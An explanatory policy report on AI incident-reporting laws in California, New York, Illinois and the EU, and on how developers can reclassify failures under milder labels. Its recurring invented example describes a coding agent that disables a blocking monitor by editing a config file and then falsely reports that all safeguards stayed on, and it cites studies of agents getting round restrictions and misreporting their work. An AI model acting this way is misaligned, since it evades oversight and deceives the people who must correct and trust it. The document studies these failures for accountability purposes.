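# How mandatory AI incident-reporting definitions create incentives to reclassify failures

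## How an AI failure becomes a reported incident, and where its label matters

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority or a shared archive about an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Reporting was mostly voluntary for years, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require some AI developers to report. Each law has a reporting trigger, the set of facts that makes a failure reportable. The developer usually decides first whether its own failure meets the trigger, so how it describes the failure can affect whether it reports it. Reclassification means describing or categorising a failure so that it falls outside a trigger that a neutral assessor would say it meets.

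Governments collect these reports partly as an early warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study cited in state law, argues that a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to list the harms in advance. Governments also want to learn from failures. Pooled reports can expose a weakness that several companies' products share, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that they help people test whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate risk. Reports also serve accountability, since a government that knows about a failure can ask what the company did about it. Learning and accountability are hard to combine, because a company that expects blame has reason to word its reports defensively. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points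 out that aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses under a no-blame principle.

### From the silent monitor to the state's inbox

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company leaves a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) to repair a data pipeline overnight. A monitor, a separate program that reads the agent's commands and blocks risky ones, keeps blocking one step of the repair. The agent edits a configuration file, the monitor stops blocking commands, and the repair succeeds. The agent then writes in its closing summary that every safeguard stayed on. Nobody is hurt and no data leaves the company.

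The invented case is plausible, since AI agents have behaved in similar ways. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent testing group METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception. The invented case goes slightly further, because none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs. Similar behavior does occur in everyday work, however. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, found severe cases of agents weakening review in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents misreporting their work in about 2%.

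Somebody has to notice a failure before it can be reported to a government. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual monitoring: fast filters on a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers for whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. The developer owns all of these and also does the triage, discarding false alarms and assigning a severity level to the rest. People still catch many incidents that the monitoring misses. The paper cites research on generative AI cloud services which found that humans, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of production incidents. In the pipeline case, the agent switched off the usual alarm, so discovery may depend on an engineer wondering why the log has a six-hour gap.

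The engineer then writes up the failure, and could title the ticket "monitor outage after configuration change, agent summary inaccurate" or "agent disabled oversight and concealed it". Both titles are accurate, but the first probably sends the ticket to the infrastructure team, and the second to the safety team and perhaps a lawyer. Outsiders usually learn of a failure only in the words the company has chosen. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that showed "unwanted behavior" during monitored use. OpenAI found the behaviour and paused access to the model, and it also chose how to describe what happened.

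Someone at the company, most likely a lawyer, then compares the internal description with the law's reporting trigger. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the reportable event is a "critical safety incident". One of the four categories of such incidents covers certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, even when nobody is hurt. A lawyer who sees only the outage ticket may not think of that category.

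If a failure qualifies as an incident under SB 53, a frontier developer (a company that trains models above a set computing threshold) must report it within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was using the model internally. If the developer decides that a failure does not qualify, the reporting provisions do not require it to file anything, including its reasons for that decision.

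The government takes part only after that. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports that developers send, and it or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The developer therefore controls detection, description and comparison, and the state normally hears of an event only if all three steps favour reporting. Other people can also raise concerns. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal that members of the public can use, and SB 53 protects certain employees who raise serious dangers. But a member of the public would first have to know about a failure inside the company, such as a network monitor that had stopped working.

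### Six words for one night's work

The ticket could have carried several other labels, and the common ones are easy to confuse because people use them as if only one could apply.

| Term | Meaning | In the pipeline case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system plays a part in causing harm; some definitions add near misses | No harm, so not an incident in the narrow sense |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused the harm but did not | Depends on what the agent could reach while nobody was watching |
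| Malfunction | A system not performing as intended, whatever the cause | Yes |
| Ordinary defect | A flaw in code, settings or instructions that an engineer can find and repair | Yes: the agent had permission to edit the monitor's settings |
| Behavioural failure | The model itself pursued an unintended course of action | Yes: it got round a restriction and misreported it |
| Misalignment | A mismatch between what the model pursues and what its developer or user intended | A likely explanation, which needs evidence |

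An engineer who calls the event a permissions bug is right, but a safety researcher who calls it misalignment may be right too. The permission is the defect that needs repair, while misalignment is a possible explanation for why the model acted as it did once the defect made that possible. Fixing the permission would stop this agent from touching this monitor, but it would still be unclear what the agent would do at the next obstacle.

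SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a case that shows the overlap. An OpenAI agent ran into an access restriction and tried several ways around it before giving up and complying. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop, so the defect in the instructions was only part of the cause.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that agent failures have layered causes. They sort these into system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. An agent that leaks private data after reading a malicious web page has a system problem (it did not screen its inputs well enough) and a contextual one (the page). Where a factor could go in either group, they advise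 putting it wherever it best helps someone find a fix. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it also means that an honest classification depends on what the classifier wants it for.

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls how the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, chose the word "incidents". They rejected "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because those terms left out intentional harm, and "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" because they did not sound like events. McGregor also observes that companies need to catalogue accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but that product liability makes those categories politically difficult. A plaintiff could use the same records against the company.

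Disagreement over labels isn't much of a problem for an archive. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful because the schemes help answer different questions. They argue that legal definitions are different because they fix obligations. The database can file the silent monitor under two headings, but a company reading a statute has to decide whether it must report the event to the state.

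### Harm done and harm avoided

Definitions of an incident divide most sharply over whether anything bad has to happen. The best-known definition that requires actual harm comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

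- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, and Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. An event can be an incident without a malfunction. If a hospital's system injures a patient, the event is an incident whether the hospital blames a software fault or a careless user, so the hospital gains nothing by relabelling the cause.

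The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The system need not be the sole cause, but editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have led to harm and an outside factor that interrupted it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore counts, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built into the system.

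Under the OECD's wording, the silent monitor is at most a hazard. Under the database's rules, its label depends on further details. If the unmonitored agent was about to wipe a customer's records and an engineer who happened to be awake revoked its access, that looks like near harm. If a second automated safeguard had blocked the command instead, it probably would not count. Atherton and McGregor also presume that the database excludes model errors confined to testing. The database works from public documents, so its editors would need somebody to publish the story first.

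A definition that requires actual harm depends less on the developer's opinion, since a death or a blackout is hard to rename, though the company can still dispute the cause. But it gives less warning. A definition that includes potential harm can make the silent monitor reportable before its successor does damage, but somebody has to judge what might have happened, and the person best placed to do so works for the developer. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm, while SB 53 combines harm-based categories with the one on deception. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries build near-miss tracking into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

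### Four histories behind a missing report

Suppose a year passes and California has received no report about the silent monitor. Perhaps a routine restart brought the monitor back the next morning and nobody noticed the gap in the log.

Perhaps the company noticed the failure, but the law did not cover it. This is a coverage gap, where the failure falls outside the reporting trigger however anyone describes it. If the trigger requires injury or damage, the agent's deception would not be reportable, because no one was harmed.

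The incident may also have been genuinely borderline. SB 53's deception category applies only where the model's conduct shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two careful lawyers with the full logs could disagree about whether one night's work on a data pipeline meets that standard.

The company may instead have reclassified the event. In that case, a neutral assessor with the same logs would have said that it met the reporting trigger, but the company recorded it as a monitoring outage. This doesn't require anyone to have lied, because there was an outage.

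Only reclassification is evidence that reporting definitions reward milder descriptions. A company that never detected a failure did not choose how to describe it. It may have had a reason not to look very hard, but that incentive concerns monitoring budgets, and different wording in the statute would not obviously change it. A failure that falls in a coverage gap is not reportable however it is described, so the company gains nothing by softening the description. A single borderline call is weak evidence of motive, because an assessor with no stake might have made the same one. A long run of borderline calls that all went against reporting would be suspicious, but an outsider would need to see all the company's borderline calls, including the cases it did report.

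Outsiders rarely have anything like that. To work out what happened, they would need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and documentation of the system around it. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary public databases usually lack such sensitive material. To work out whether the company reclassified the event, outsiders would also need the internal ticket and the legal assessment. From outside, an incident that a company chose not to report looks the same as one it didn't catch. METR has had more access than most, and it still cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies "didn't report to us or to the public, or which they didn't catch".

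METR's catalogue shows how much outsiders depend on the companies for information. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's published model documentation, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the wider pilot study behind the catalogue, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's large share may well reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave, and a count of reports sent to a government would have the same weakness. An outsider can distinguish reclassification from the innocent explanations only if enough facts about a failure are public to compare with both the developer's description and the text of the law.

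## What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require to be reported

An outsider checking a company's description of an event against the law has two legal definitions to work from. The European Union wrote one in 2024. California wrote a different one into the first state law, passed in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later copied it word for word. The state definition mainly covers injury, catastrophe and deception by a model. The EU definition covers harm, including some harms that the states leave out, such as unlawful discrimination, but has no category for deception.

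### Who must report in California, and what

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards that total. Developers of smaller models may report incidents but need not.

The Act defines a "large" frontier developer as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face fines. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could therefore withhold a required report without being fined under the Act.

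A critical safety incident is any one of these events:

- **Weight theft or tampering.** Someone without authorisation gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control.** There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
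- **Deception.** A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Act's categories require very different amounts of harm. A single injury, such as a broken wrist, is enough for loss of control or weight theft, while catastrophic harm requires a disaster. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is injured, the weight-theft category does not apply, whatever the weights were worth. Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. The Act does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

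The catastrophic-harm and deception categories both rely on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large disaster. The disaster has to involve death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

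- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The term excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining the model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

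Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a shipping company and wrecks its systems. The event fits the catastrophic-harm category if the damage comes to $1.2 billion, but probably not if it comes to $300 million and nobody is injured, because the Act does not define a risk of that size as "catastrophic". The smaller break-in could still be reportable if the agent also deceived its developer, since the deception category requires only a material increase in the risk of catastrophe.

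The silent monitor example from the previous section fits most of the deception category, since nobody was testing the agent for that behaviour. Besides the question of catastrophic risk, a lawyer would have to decide whether writing a false summary counts as a deceptive technique used "to subvert" the monitoring.

SB 53 has a second, wider definition of the same term in its whistleblower provisions, which are in California's Labor Code. This definition includes weight theft that leads to property damage or loss, even if nobody is injured, and it also covers models below the frontier threshold. It helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't change what the developer must report.

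### California's deadlines, fines and confidentiality

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", meaning an event that meets the definition. The Act sets no separate deadline for a suspected incident. When the 24-hour limit for imminent danger applies, the developer must tell whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. This need not be the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the ordinary reports.

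A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, but the reporting section does not require it to. An early, mild account could therefore stay on file after an investigation has found something worse. Leaving it there would carry some legal risk, because the Act separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. That ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

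A large frontier developer that fails to report or makes misleading statements can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one unreported incident is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

Before officials pass the confidential reports to other parts of government, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The legislature and the governor will receive anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. These will give only aggregated information about incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise those same interests. The summaries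 could show how many reports arrived and of what kind, but they are much less likely to show incidents that developers chose not to report, unless an employee or a member of the public reported them.

Some of California's other sources of information do not depend on a developer calling anything an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Cal OES portal takes these summaries as well as incident reports.

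Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A company that breaks its own framework violates the Act. For example, a company that promises to escalate every case of a disabled monitor to a review board must do so, even though the Act itself does not require that procedure.

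California's definitions of who must report may change faster than its definition of what they must report. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature did not include "critical safety incident" in that list. It also instructed that the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which gives the Attorney General an argument for reading the categories broadly if a dispute reaches court.

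*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, calls the Act a critical first step but argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### How New York came to use the same definition

New York nearly adopted something broader. The first version of its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), used the term "safety incident". Actual critical harm counted, and so did any of these events if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

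- a frontier model autonomously behaving in ways its user had not requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

None of those events required an injury or proof that the model had deceived its developer. The silent monitor incident would arguably have fitted two of them, because the agent did something nobody had asked for and a technical control failed. The company would still have had to decide whether the incident was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. But it could not have avoided the definition by arguing that the agent's summary was careless rather than deceptive.

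The first version was narrower in some other ways. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, so its casualty threshold was about twice California's. Only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models had to report, and they had 72 hours to notify the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The maximum penalties were far higher than California's, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

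Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then reached a kind of compromise common in New York, in which the governor signs the bill the legislature passed and the legislature passes a second bill with the changes she wants.

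City & State (2025) reports that Hochul's proposal had followed California in allowing 15 days and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. The legislature regained some of its terms in the final deal, which restored the 72-hour deadline and extended the duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the replacement on 27 March 2026.

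The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the first version's text and defines a critical safety incident using California's four categories and wording. The broader "safety incident" therefore never took effect. Papers that say RAISE covers autonomous behaviour or failed controls describe the repealed text.

New York kept a stricter test for when the reporting period begins. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose an engineer finds the six-hour gap in the log on Monday, and by Wednesday the team has recovered the agent's commands and its false summary. If those facts would give a reasonable person grounds to believe that the event meets the definition, the 72 hours begin on Wednesday, even if the company's lawyers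 take another month to decide. The four categories are worded the same as California's, but a developer in New York has less room to delay reporting by leaving the question open.

Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits are a tenth of those in the first version. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but the office must publish annual summaries from January 2028.

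The office has some powers that California's lacks. It may write rules to carry out the law and consider requiring more information from developers, including after a critical safety incident. Its annual report must include any changes it recommends to the law, which could include changes to the definition of an incident.

### Illinois and the emerging common standard

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It again uses the same four categories and definition of catastrophic risk. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law builds on those of California and New York to create a state-driven national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis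 for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

Illinois requires developers to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Penalties match New York's, and the reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The first annual summary is due by January 2029.

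Illinois mainly adds an outside audit. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first US state to require AI developers to retain independent auditors, and says most of the Act takes effect in January 2027. Audits begin in 2028. The auditor must check compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which covers the company's procedures for identifying incidents. The duty to report is in a different section. An auditor could therefore examine whether a company has a working process for spotting critical safety incidents, but the Act does not plainly require anyone to review its individual decisions not to report.

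Under all three states' legislation, a developer can satisfy the state's reporting duty by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept only a federal substitute that also required independent audits of incident reporting.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, argues that their general approach, mandatory transparency, is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the core requirements are substantially the same in all three states.

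Because the three states share a definition, companies don't have to classify one failure in three different ways. But a failure outside California's four categories is also outside New York's and Illinois's, so a single judgement inside the company can determine whether the failure is reportable in all three states. The deadlines will still differ. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, which should cover most leading models. From January 2027, a developer with customers across the country will in practice have to plan to report within 72 hours, even if California allows longer.

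### The EU's definition and its duty for high-risk systems

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act sets two conditions for a "serious incident". An AI system must have malfunctioned or been involved in some other incident, and that event must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
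- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU definition, one death is enough for a serious incident, and so is one breach of an obligation that protects fundamental rights. If a hiring system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but no category in the state laws would cover it. By contrast, the EU definition leaves out the silent monitor, whether the company calls it an outage or a deception, because the malfunction led to none of the listed harms.

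The Act uses this definition in two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must report incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. This authority is the national body that enforces product rules.

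Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

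The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so in the pipeline case a Californian company could repair the agent's permissions and retrain the model before telling anyone.

The duty is narrower for industries that already have comparable reporting rules. The maker of an AI medical device, for example, reports injuries under medical device law and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

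### The EU's duty for the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 is closer to the state laws because it covers the companies that build the largest models. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

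The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Companies that have not signed have the same duty to report and must show in some other way that they meet it.

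Signatories agree to send a first report within these periods after they become aware that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

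Signatories must report an event when they have established, or suspect with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused it. They update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Besides the harm, the reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause.

The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not list them among the harms that make an incident serious. A break-in that damages property or disrupts a power grid still meets the definition. If an intruder only looks around and leaves, a company could argue that no serious incident occurred and that the Code's deadline does not apply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was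 reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening. It published a template for incidents involving these models, and act legal notes that the Commission does not consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing. Potential fines are much larger than in the United States. The Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million.

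### What the Commission's guidance adds

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning", two key terms in Article 3(49). DLA Piper (2025) finds that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and reports broad criticism from companies trying to build a compliance process around them. The European Commission has issued draft guidance that attempts to settle such questions for high-risk systems (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft's stated purposes for reporting include early warning for authorities, accountability for providers and prompt corrective measures (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025).

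Under the draft, "incident or malfunctioning" has a broad meaning. A wrong classification, a sharp drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour can each qualify if one of the listed harms follows. A provider therefore gains little by arguing that its system did not malfunction, because the event can still count as an "incident".

The draft also clarifies what it means for a system to lead to harm "indirectly". Suppose an AI system misreads a scan, and a doctor relies on the result and gives the patient the wrong treatment, causing serious harm. Under the draft, the system indirectly led to that harm, so the provider cannot avoid reporting simply because a human made the final decision. The provider still has to judge whether the system's error contributed, and it can dispute that it did, for instance if a hospital has evidence that the doctor had settled on the treatment before seeing the scan.

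The guidance interprets the Act but cannot change it, and only the EU's courts can settle what the definition means. The guidance concerns Article 73, so it applies to general-purpose models only by analogy, although both reporting duties use the same definition.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws in force. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027, so neither state requires a report about anything a developer discovered and dealt with during 2026.

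In the EU, the Article 55 duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work in November.

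Article 73's start date is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start those rules on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

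The postponement covers the chapter that determines which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may formally be unchanged. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that identify those systems have been postponed, so in practice most providers probably owe no Article 73 reports before December 2027.

The Commission published the draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the postponement removed much of the reason for that date. The readings described above come from the draft, so they are the Commission's provisional view unless a final text confirms them.

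The table compares the five duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Harm required | Cause required | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force) | Death or injury for weight theft and loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; none for deception | Weight theft, loss of control or a catastrophic risk must lead to the harm; for deception, the model must act against its developer's controls outside a test of that behaviour | 15 days from discovering the incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
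| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
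| **EU, Article 73**, high-risk systems (probably little practical effect before December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health; critical infrastructure disruption; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | An incident or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly; a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
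| **EU, Article 55**, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Same as Article 73; the Code of Practice adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Same definition; under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

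## Where the legal tests leave room for a milder label

Under all of these laws, the developer is the first to decide whether the legal terms fit the facts. "Serious", "causing", "deceptive" and "discovering" are all open to interpretation, so a company that would rather not report can choose a milder description without writing anything false. In the EU, it can do this mostly in how it describes the harm and its cause, while in California, New York and Illinois the room is mostly in how it describes the model's behaviour.

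### How bad the harm was

Suppose a frontier model controlling warehouse robots fails to stop when a supervisor tells it to and sends a robot into a worker. She falls, has a headache for two days and never sees a doctor. Two of the categories in California's SB 53 require "bodily injury" if nobody has died, but the law does not define the term. The company could write "worker shaken, no treatment needed" and decide that no injury occurred. That might work in all three states, but the argument isn't strong. Elsewhere, SB 53 uses "serious injury" and "serious physical injury", which suggests that plain "bodily injury" includes minor ones.

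The word "bodily" leaves more room for a milder label. If a model escapes its developer's control and threatens someone for a month, and the victim then cannot work for half a year, the company can record psychological distress and no bodily injury.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* clarifies the EU's vaguer-sounding test, "serious harm to a person's health", by listing outcomes that a hospital would usually document. These include a hospital stay, temporary loss of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant activities of daily life. The warehouse worker's headache would probably not qualify, but the threatened person's breakdown probably would.

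"Serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure is easier to argue about. Suppose a general-purpose model working as an agent at a water utility wipes the control system, leaving a city without running water for four days. Engineers rebuild the system from backups, and the model's developer reports a "temporary disruption, service restored". The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it contaminates the water or corrupts essential records that nobody can reliably restore. If the backups were complete, a neutral assessor would agree with the developer, and the disruption would fall into a coverage gap unless it had also caused another listed harm. If three weeks of chemical dosing records cannot be recovered, people could disagree about whether those records were essential, and the developer's description omits the loss. Under the draft, a provider that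 cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should still send an initial report.

The draft also leaves room for a milder label where the Act does not. Under the Act, a single breach of fundamental rights obligations is enough to require a report. The draft would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", to spare authorities reports that need no action, but it sets no numerical threshold. If a recruitment system rejected 14 applicants because of their ethnicity, its provider could call these "isolated errors affecting 14 people" and not report them. The draft is more precise about property damage, which must stop the property from serving its purpose and should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

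### What caused the harm

A system that ranks emergency calls puts a man with a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and he dies. The provider finds that the dispatcher had picked the wrong symptom from a menu, and records the cause as "operator error".

Under the Commission's draft, the system's mistake caused the death if the man would not have died, or would probably not have died, without it. The draft excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use" and from unexpected errors by users, but it covers misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Calling a failure "operator error" therefore exempts it from reporting in the EU only if the error was unexpected. A dispatcher who has to choose among sixty symptoms in a few seconds will sometimes choose wrongly, so that error is arguably foreseeable. But the provider, which designed the menu, makes the first decision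 about whether it was.

The states' categories also use causal words, since loss of control must be "causing" death or injury. In the warehouse case, the company may discover that a contractor had wired the stop button to the wrong system, so the model never received the instruction. "Contractor misconfiguration" would then be a fair description, and it is doubtful whether that counts as losing control of the model. If the company instead finds in the logs that the model received the instruction and carried on, the same label leaves out the most important fact.

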